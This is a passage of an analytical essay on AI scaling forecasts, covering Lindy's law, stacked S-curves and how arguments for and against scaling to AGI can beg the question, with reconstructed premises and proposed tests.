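### Objections to Lindy's law

The answer depends heavily on the start date. The chance that the trend ends within two years is about 3% counting from the neural networks of the 1950s, 13% from the deep learning breakthrough of 2012, and 50% from the first reasoning models in 2024. Alexander admits that 2019 is a somewhat arbitrary start date. He also describes the rule as measuring the time since a trend last changed shape, and by that standard the count should start in late 2024, when growth in METR's time horizon sped up. That change also shows that a trend can end without a slowdown.

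Lindy's law fails for things that age. The human death rate doubles about every ten years after age 35 (Richmond and Roehner, 2015, *Predictive implications of Gompertz's law*), so a 90-year-old can't expect to live another 90 years. The law works better for things that don't wear out. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) studied how long facts last before newer ones replace them. In all six groups of Wikipedia facts that it modelled, older facts were less likely to be replaced. The same was true of nine of ten groups in simulated medical records, with the exception of chemotherapy drugs, which doctors give on a fixed schedule.

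Growth in training compute clearly becomes more likely to end the longer it lasts, because each year of it uses up more of the available power and money. Alexander's formula gives a seven-year trend a 25% chance of lasting at least 21 more years. At fourfold growth a year, that would multiply compute by about four trillion, but the limited supply of electricity alone makes such growth very unlikely beyond the mid-2030s. Growth in ability might last longer if algorithms keep improving, but it must still depend partly on compute, its most expensive input.

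Alexander offers Lindy's law only for cases of true ignorance, and he agrees that understanding the process is better. He asks sceptics either to present a model of AI progress or to accept the law. Most people are somewhere in between. They know a good deal about chips and power but very little about which discoveries will come next, so they can apply the law to the discoveries and rely on what they know for the rest.

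### Stacked S-curves

Sigmoids can also combine into something that looks exponential if a new method takes off as the old one flattens. If each method eventually multiplies performance by 100, three in succession multiply it by a million, and a chart of the total may show no obvious plateau. *S-Curves for Trend Forecasting* warns that research on innovation is notoriously poor, but notes that researchers using very different approaches keep finding this pattern.

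Ge and colleagues proved that if total ability is the product of several logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points, it grows exponentially before the first inflection point, more slowly after each one, and hardly at all after the last. In this idealised version, every component is present from the start, so the percentage growth rate can only fall. But the 2024 speedup shows that a new method can raise it. The version they fitted to data allows for this by adding the reasoning component only for reasoning models.

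Alberto objects that a stack of sigmoids is itself a sigmoid unless new ones never run out. That is correct, but Alberto also concedes that a stack could keep growing for longer than humanity exists. The height of the final plateau depends on how many methods remain undiscovered, and we can't infer that from the curve so far.

Alexander predicts that if language models stop improving, there will be a few months of confusion while companies try the ideas they already have, and then one will work and scaling will resume where it left off. But a new method doesn't always arrive in time. No new type of engine has extended the aircraft speed record in 50 years. AI companies have a stronger financial motive than aircraft makers had, but that doesn't guarantee they will find a new method.

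Whether a stack of growth curves counts as continued scaling depends on which method is meant. No propeller aircraft has come close to 3,500 km/h, so a sceptic in 1935 would have been right that propellers would never reach that speed, but wrong to conclude that no aircraft would. Similarly, if introducing reinforcement learning counts as a change of method and enlarging it counts as scaling, progress since 2024 includes both.

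Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that much of the recent rise in METR's chart probably came from symbolic tools, such as programs that run and check code, rather than from scaling models. If so, the chart is poor evidence for scaling alone. But GPT-2 could have done very little with a code interpreter, so the value of the tools also depends on the scaled model that uses them. This dependence is the reason for multiplying the curves instead of adding them.

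### What drives the curve

A forecast of a plateau needs a reason, from outside the growth curve, for progress to slow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reinforcement learning takes 1% of a company's training compute and grows tenfold a year, while the total grows fourfold. Its share then grows 2.5-fold a year and reaches 100% after about five years. After that, reinforcement learning compute can grow only as fast as the total, so any progress that depended on the faster growth should slow down. This forecast could be wrong, but it includes a date for the slowdown, and outsiders could check its assumptions if companies published their spending.

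Knowing the mechanism behind growth doesn't always let forecasters give a precise date for when it will level off. Alexander says one can forecast an epidemic from how fast it spreads, how likely patients are to recover and how many people can still catch it. Castro and colleagues are much less optimistic, because small uncertainties in exponential growth soon produce very different outcomes. Forecasters who know the mechanism still know what to measure and can put an upper limit on the number of cases.

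Different AI abilities will probably follow different curves, because reinforcement learning favours tasks with checkable answers. In METR's November tests, models continued to improve exponentially on some such tasks, but when models designed evaluations for METR's staff, the staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Across tasks of all lengths, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. Anyone who extends METR's curve from checkable software tasks to research judgement therefore needs evidence that training on those tasks improves that judgement.

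## When does an argument about scaling assume its conclusion?

Sceptics who compare scaling to climbing a tree and optimists who extend a growth curve to AGI seldom persuade each other, even when both reason correctly from their premises. Often one of the premises is something that only a person who already accepted the conclusion would grant. Philosophers call this begging the question. (In everyday English the phrase now often means raising a question, which is something else.)

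### Valid arguments that prove nothing

Walton (2006) gives a simple example in *Epistemic and Dialectical Models of Begging the Question*. Kyle doubts that the Bay of Islands is in New Zealand and asks Paris to prove it. Paris replies that the Bay of Islands is in New Zealand, therefore the Bay of Islands is in New Zealand. This argument is valid, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the premise is, but it can't remove Kyle's doubt because he doubts the premise just as much. Walton explains that a useful argument needs premises that the doubter accepts, or could come to accept, without relying on the conclusion.

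The circularity is usually harder to spot. In another of Walton's examples, a bank manager asks Smith for a credit reference. Smith says that Jones will vouch for him, and when the manager asks whether Jones can be trusted, Smith says yes. No statement repeats another, but they only help if the manager already trusts Smith.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies*, the fault lies in how we know the premises, not in the logic. It discusses this argument:

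1. All members of the committee are old Etonians (former pupils of Eton College).
2. Fortesque is a member of the committee.
3. Therefore Fortesque is an old Etonian.

If we can only establish that every member is an old Etonian by checking each one, we have to find out where Fortesque went to school before we can use the argument. But if a bylaw admits only old Etonians, we can know the premise without checking Fortesque, and the argument becomes useful. A sceptic who says that no language model can reason needs a similar general rule, such as a mechanism that applies to every model, because a list of models that have failed doesn't cover the next one.

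### It depends on who is listening

Whether an argument begs the question can depend on what the other side already accepts. Suppose everyone agrees that murder is wrong, and someone argues that capital punishment is wrong because it is murder. This gives no reason to anyone who thinks capital punishment is justified killing, because they don't accept that it is murder. The philosopher David Sanford notes in *Begging the Question* that we usually judge this by the beliefs of the person the argument is meant for, although some arguments beg the question in all circumstances.

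Whether an argument assumes its conclusion can also depend on how the speaker came to believe the premise. Ritola (2009), in *Two Accounts of Begging the Question*, considers the argument that Jones has never married and is therefore a bachelor. This is a good argument from someone who has seen the municipal records. But suppose the speaker first guessed from Jones's appearance that he was a bachelor, inferred that he had never married, and then forgot about the guess. If the speaker now argues that Jones is a bachelor because he has never married, the reasoning is circular. Similarly, someone who has decided that machines can't think may describe everything they do as imitation, and later cite the imitation as the reason machines can't think.

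An argument can have a weak premise without assuming its conclusion. For example, the claim that developers will run out of text by 2028 may be false, but people can check it without first deciding whether scaling has a limit.

### Three sceptical arguments

In the reconstructions below, bold type marks the premise that the other side disputes. The first uses the moon analogy as a proof.

1. A method can't reach a goal that lies beyond the most it can achieve.
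2. **AGI lies beyond the most that scaling can achieve.**
3. Therefore scaling can't reach AGI.

The tree and the moon illustrate the first premise, which nobody disputes. The second premise restates the conclusion, much as Paris's reply to Kyle does. The comparison with a tree gives an optimist no reason to accept that second premise.

The next argument is about reasoning.

1. Language models only match patterns.
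2. **Matching patterns is not reasoning.**
3. Therefore language models do not reason.

"Matching patterns" could mean finding a stored passage that resembles the question and copying what came next. The second premise is then plausible, but the first is probably false, since no stored passage contained the new proofs of 2026. The phrase could also mean detecting any regularity and using it. Models do match patterns in that sense, but so does a mathematician who notices that a new problem has the same structure as an old one, so an optimist won't accept the second premise. The argument looks convincing only if the phrase changes meaning between the premises, which is the fallacy of equivocation.

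Freethought Blogs' *A psychic's con* (2025) quotes a writer named Bjarnason as saying that language models are not brains and share none of the mechanisms with which people and animals think. The blog objects that this simply asserts that thinking is something brains do. The objection seems right if Bjarnason meant the difference in mechanism to settle whether language models think, because the two sides disagree about whether another mechanism could also produce thought.

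Showing that models do not reason also doesn't show that there is any task they can't do. To argue for such a limit, a sceptic has to add the premise that some task requires reasoning, and a model that succeeds at the task then refutes the argument. The sceptic can still reply that the task didn't require reasoning after all. *One Man's Modus Ponens* describes the general form of this reply, in which someone who is sure that a conclusion is false rejects one of the premises.

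This reply is sometimes correct. In *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, the AI researcher Joar Skalse points out that many people expected chess programs to need abstract ideas such as controlling the centre, but search turned out to be enough. However, a sceptic who gives this reply after every success is choosing premises to fit the conclusion.

The third sceptical argument starts from a single error.

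1. A leading model makes an elementary mistake.
2. **No amount of scaling would stop models making mistakes of this kind.**
3. A system that makes such mistakes is not an AGI.
4. Therefore scaling can't produce AGI.

People often assert the second premise just by calling a mistake "fundamental", but the mistake itself supports only the first. Errors that vary between attempts and over time are poor evidence of a permanent limit. In the comments on Skalse's post, one reader reported that ChatGPT could multiply four-digit numbers by writing out the steps. Another asked it for 1,024 × 2,047 twice and got two different wrong answers. The first reader then tried again and also got wrong answers, though ChatGPT had answered correctly five weeks earlier.

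Skalse's own example was better because it contrasted two results. GPT-3 could play chess but couldn't solve a maze described in words, even one with only about five positions. This suggested that GPT-3 had memorised many chess positions but had not learned how to search. The second premise needs an explanation like this, but one that also applies to larger models. Skalse thought it was still undecided whether language models mostly memorise or mostly understand.

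### Three optimistic arguments

The first optimistic argument extends a growth curve.

1. The length of the tasks that AI can complete has grown exponentially for years.
2. **This growth will continue until AI becomes AGI.**
3. Therefore AI will become AGI.

The phrase "until AI becomes AGI" builds the conclusion into the second premise. Someone who expects growth to level off sooner can accept the whole record and still reject that premise. If we replaced the phrase with "for another year", the record would give the premise some support, but the conclusion would no longer follow.

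The argument also assumes that AGI lies somewhere on this curve. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* complains that many readers took METR's first study of task lengths as confirmation that AGI would arrive within five years. It argues that the study showed little about AGI beyond giving evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. Lee points out that METR's tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify. Tasks at work often depend on other people, and the goal may change along the way, so METR's curve could keep rising without showing that AI can cope with such conditions.

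The second optimistic argument is about emergence.

1. Larger models have gained abilities that smaller ones lacked.
2. **Every ability that today's models lack is one that greater scale would bring.**
3. Therefore whatever is missing will emerge with scale.

There is good evidence for the first premise. In the post for OpenAI, Pachocki recalls that GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, GPT-3 could learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, and GPT-4 could make productive use of a chain of thought. This record makes it reasonable to expect that further scaling will bring some new abilities, but it doesn't show that scaling will bring any particular one, let alone all of them. Pachocki predicts only that there will be some further transformative abilities, so the prediction isn't evidence that every gap will close.

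The third argument goes from predicting text to general intelligence. Skalse sets out a common version, which begins with the claim that next-word prediction is "AI-complete", meaning that solving it would also solve every other problem in AI. The reason given is that a good enough predictor could answer any question by predicting what an expert would write. Language models improve steadily at prediction, so on this argument they will be AGIs if scaling takes them to human level.

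As Skalse notes, this version fails because even GPT-1 was better than people at guessing the next word. Human-level prediction clearly isn't enough, so the argument has to require something closer to perfect prediction:

1. A system that predicted text well enough would be an AGI.
2. Language models predict text better as developers add parameters, data and compute.
3. **They will predict it well enough with amounts of data and compute that people can supply.**
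4. Therefore scaling will produce AGI.

Supporters often leave out the third premise. To show that they need it, Skalse imagines a program that stores its training text in a huge table. Given a passage in the table, it predicts the word that most often came next, and otherwise it guesses at random. With enough text, this program would also approach the best possible predictions. But a table of every possible ten-token passage, with 100,000 different tokens, would need 10⁵⁰ entries, about as many as there are atoms in the Earth. So the fact that a method keeps improving doesn't show that it will get there in practice, and for anyone who grants the first two premises, the conclusion depends entirely on the third.

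### What must a good predictor learn?

Skalse also considers the possibility that training might build the components of general intelligence inside a network long before its predictions were perfect. The lookup table would then be irrelevant, because it develops no such components.

A commenter on the post gave a reason to expect this. People who write on the internet use logic, propose hypotheses and analyse evidence, so the simplest program that predicts their text would probably do the same. Developers could then chain these steps together to do science.

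Skalse replied that training almost certainly doesn't find the simplest program. A language model might instead learn a vast collection of shallow rules that together produce convincing text but fail on unfamiliar problems. Skalse suggested imagining a giant random forest, a system that combines many decision trees, trained on the same text as GPT-3. It would also improve with more data, but few people would expect it to become an AGI.

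One commenter thought a big enough random forest might well become intelligent, and asked why shallow rules couldn't add up to intelligence. Even a model that sees words in scrambled order, such as "= 32 44 +", has to add or subtract to predict the missing number. But the commenter accepted that random forests were less promising than neural networks, because researchers would probably have noticed if random forests generalised better.

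Skalse's objection still matters because two systems can predict familiar text equally well but differ on new problems. Neither side begs the question, since researchers can test models on problems unlike their training data. The mathematical results of 2026 support the commenter's position in that field. But developers had also used reinforcement learning by then, so the results don't show that predicting text was enough.

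### When the definition moves

How far such results can be attributed to scaling depends on what counts as scaling. Someone who chooses the definition only after seeing a result can defend either position indefinitely.

| Event | How a sceptic can explain it | How an optimist can explain it |
|---|---|---|
| o3 outperforms GPT-4.5 | Reinforcement learning is a new method, not scaling | Reinforcement learning uses compute, so it is scaling |
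| GPT-4.5 gains little from ten times the compute | Scaling has reached its limit | The model was still too small, or something went wrong in training |
| AI proves famous conjectures | The proof checker made the difference | The proofs needed large models |

Some of these explanations may be right. But a sceptic who credits every success to something other than scaling will never have to admit that scaling worked, because any future AGI will include some technique that GPT-3 lacked. Similarly, an optimist who counts every new technique as scaling will credit scaling for any AGI, however it is built.

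The two sides don't always choose the definitions one would expect. Another commenter objected to Skalse that OpenAI had turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT and ChatGPT by training it on carefully chosen data, not by making it much bigger. Skalse, who was presenting the sceptical case, preferred the broader definition of scaling and counted these systems as big transformers with "comparably minor things added on top". The commenter answered that these additions had produced huge gains. Skalse agreed, and said the real question was whether AGI required new theoretical breakthroughs. This is a better question than whether InstructGPT counts as scaling, although people could still disagree about what counts as a breakthrough.

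A similar choice is harder to notice in Pachocki's account of AI development in the OpenAI post. It describes pretraining as creating a model's latent abilities, while prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning "elicit" them. On this description, the abilities that set o3 apart from GPT-4o were already present after pretraining, even though the two had almost the same loss. That could be true, but it needs evidence other than o3's success. Researchers could, for example, give the pretrained model many thousands of attempts at problems that only o3 solves. If it sometimes succeeded, reinforcement learning would look more like elicitation, but if it never did, the later training probably added something new.

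It is reasonable to change the definition of scaling if people disclose the change and apply the new definition to earlier results too. For example, someone who counts reinforcement learning as scaling in order to claim o3 as a success can't also cite sceptics' claims about pretraining alone as failed predictions about "scaling".

### Could a doubter accept the premise?

One test of whether an argument begs the question is whether someone who rejects its conclusion could have a reason to accept its premises. The premise that scaling cannot produce AGI fails this test.

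Skalse's argument about memory does not assume its conclusion. An optimist can accept that a released model's parameters are fixed, and that further training on new material tends to make it lose what it learned before (catastrophic forgetting). The disagreement is over the further claim that an AGI needs to learn by changing its parameters. Evidence could settle the premise that Skalse and one commenter disputed. The commenter thought that ChatGPT could learn from its conversations through later fine-tuning, while Skalse doubted that this would come close to human learning.

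### Does the argument prove too much?

An argument proves too much if the same reasoning would also establish something obviously false. Slate Star Codex's *Proving Too Much* (2013) gives the example of the argument that you can't be an atheist because nobody can disprove God's existence. By the same reasoning, you couldn't disbelieve in Bigfoot either.

Arguments against language models often assume their conclusion, because people share many of the models' weaknesses. A satire from the blog Astral Codex Ten, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *God, … Some of Your Early Work on Neural Networks Was Genuinely Groundbreaking, …* (2025), has the devil, Iblis, argue that humans don't truly understand mathematics. Iblis finds a person who can solve familiar problems but not an unfamiliar one that needs the same method, and a woman with a PhD who can't draw a good map of Europe from memory. God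 replies that humans can hold only about seven things in mind at once without a scratchpad. If such failures don't show that people lack understanding, we need some further reason to conclude that the same failures show models lack it.

The commenter on Skalse's post applied this test to most of it. One argument in the post, from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, is that anyone who can think of a blue block on a red block can also think of a red block on a blue one, which suggests that thoughts are built from parts that can be recombined, like words in a sentence. Neural networks supposedly don't represent things this way, so they should eventually reach a limit. The commenter objected that the same could be said of the brain, since the strengths of its connections don't look like words in a sentence either.

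Skalse replied that the brain probably doesn't learn by gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters. A network could in principle contain representations like Fodor's, but gradient descent might be unlikely to produce them. This reply preserves the conclusion, but the argument now depends on an added premise about training. Often the most useful result of the test is that a sceptic has to say which difference between people and models matters, even though the test doesn't show that the two are alike.

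Optimists' arguments can also fail this test. An argument from steady improvement alone would imply that Skalse's lookup table leads to AGI, even though nobody could ever build AGI that way.

### What result would count against it?

A claim about what AI will do should rule something out. The claim that whatever is missing will emerge with scale rules out nothing if the optimist doesn't specify how much scale is needed, because they can answer every failure by asking for a bigger model. Pachocki's forecast is better because it gives a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, but it doesn't specify which abilities to expect, so people could still argue over whether it had come true. Likewise, no result could count against the claim that models lack "true" understanding if the sceptic can't name a task that requires it.

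A forecast with a date and a probability is much easier to judge. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, reports that in a 2022 tournament, forecasters with excellent records gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved that score in July 2025. Someone who had said 50% would have given this outcome about 22 times as much probability. One such forecast isn't enough to decide between two views of AI, but a few dozen would be strong evidence.

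Mathematical theorems are an exception, since an experiment can test only whether their assumptions fit real AI systems.

### Questioning an inference

People who bring up trees and ladders often only want to show that an opponent's conclusion doesn't follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that one can do this by giving a similar argument with true premises and a false conclusion. It would therefore be unfair to treat every such remark as a failed proof.

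Skalse uses a ladder as a counterexample, much as Dreyfus used the tree. In Skalse's example, a scientist points out that a ladder's height grows in proportion to the material in it, and concludes that a big enough project could build one to the moon. The counterexample doesn't assume its conclusion, because it works even if scaling does lead to AGI. Skalse says that the post doesn't strongly refute the scaling hypothesis and that some of its points address only the usual argument for it.

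Skalse's examples from AI itself are somewhat stronger evidence. Decision trees can identify 45% of the pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, but they can't reach 99%. A search method that beats anyone at chess can't beat the best players at Go. These cases are evidence that early success can fail to carry over to a harder version of a problem. But Skalse chose methods that had fallen short, so the examples don't show how often this happens.

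A writer can easily slip from questioning an inference to asserting a limit. *Scaling False Peaks* (Henney, 2022) responds to Nando de Freitas, a research director at DeepMind, who wrote "It's all about scale now! The game is over!" after the company released Gato, a single model trained on 604 tasks, from playing Atari games to controlling a robot. Henney fairly asked why anyone who had reached base camp should expect to reach the summit by the same approach. But Henney also wrote that Gato was "at best" a false summit on the right path. That claim rules out the possibility that scaling Gato would be enough, and the base camp comparison gives no reason to rule it out.

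Refuting an argument for AGI doesn't show that AGI won't happen. Williams is broadly sympathetic to sceptics but knows of no conclusive argument against the view that superintelligence is imminent, and so thinks sceptics must allow that this view might be right.

### Repairing a sceptical argument

The argument from a single error becomes much stronger if it names a kind of work and explains why models would stay bad at it:

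1. An AGI must be good at work whose quality nobody can check quickly, such as choosing a line of research.
2. Language models become good at a kind of work only by training on many checked examples of it, or of work whose skills carry over.
3. Nobody can supply enough checked examples of the work in question, and skill in mathematics and programming does not carry over to it.
4. Therefore giving today's methods more compute will not produce AGI.

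An optimist could accept any of these premises on the evidence, and none of them mentions a limit to scaling. The third needs the most support. Researchers could test it by training a series of models that differ only in how much reinforcement learning they receive on mathematics and code. Experts would rate the models' research plans without knowing which model wrote each one. If the plans didn't improve while mathematics scores kept rising over a hundredfold increase in compute, that would be good evidence for the premise. If the plans improved steadily, the argument would fail. METR found that none of the evaluations designed by models was useful to its staff, which fits the premise but doesn't show how the models' usefulness changes with compute.

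Even if it succeeded, the repaired argument would establish a supply limit, because a quicker way to check such work would remove it.

### Repairing an optimistic argument

The argument from the growth curve needs a date and a reason for the growth to continue until then:

1. Since 2024, the length of software tasks that AI completes half the time has doubled every three to four months.
2. Compute, research effort and the supply of suitable training tasks will keep growing at about their present rates until October 2027.
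3. The same growth in these inputs will keep producing the same growth in task length.
4. Therefore AI will complete month-long software tasks half the time by October 2027.

The starting point for the date is 5 hours in February 2026, the low end of METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. Reaching a working month of 167 hours takes about five doublings, or 20 months at the slower rate. A sceptic who expects growth to level off eventually could still accept that the second and third premises will hold for that long. Evidence for them would include companies' spending on compute and the gain in task length from each increase in it. A clear fall in that gain would count against the argument.

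The conclusion is about software tasks, and an even chance of success is too low for much real work. To reach a conclusion about AGI, an optimist would also have to show that AI becomes reliable and that its progress carries over to most other intellectual work. Showing this would take records of how often AI succeeds at ordinary jobs in many fields, including jobs that have unclear goals and involve other people. If the length of the jobs AI could complete grew as fast as METR's measure, the curve would be good evidence about AGI. So far, Naam's figures for real tasks at OpenAI are evidence against this, because they grew more slowly than forecast between June and October 2026.
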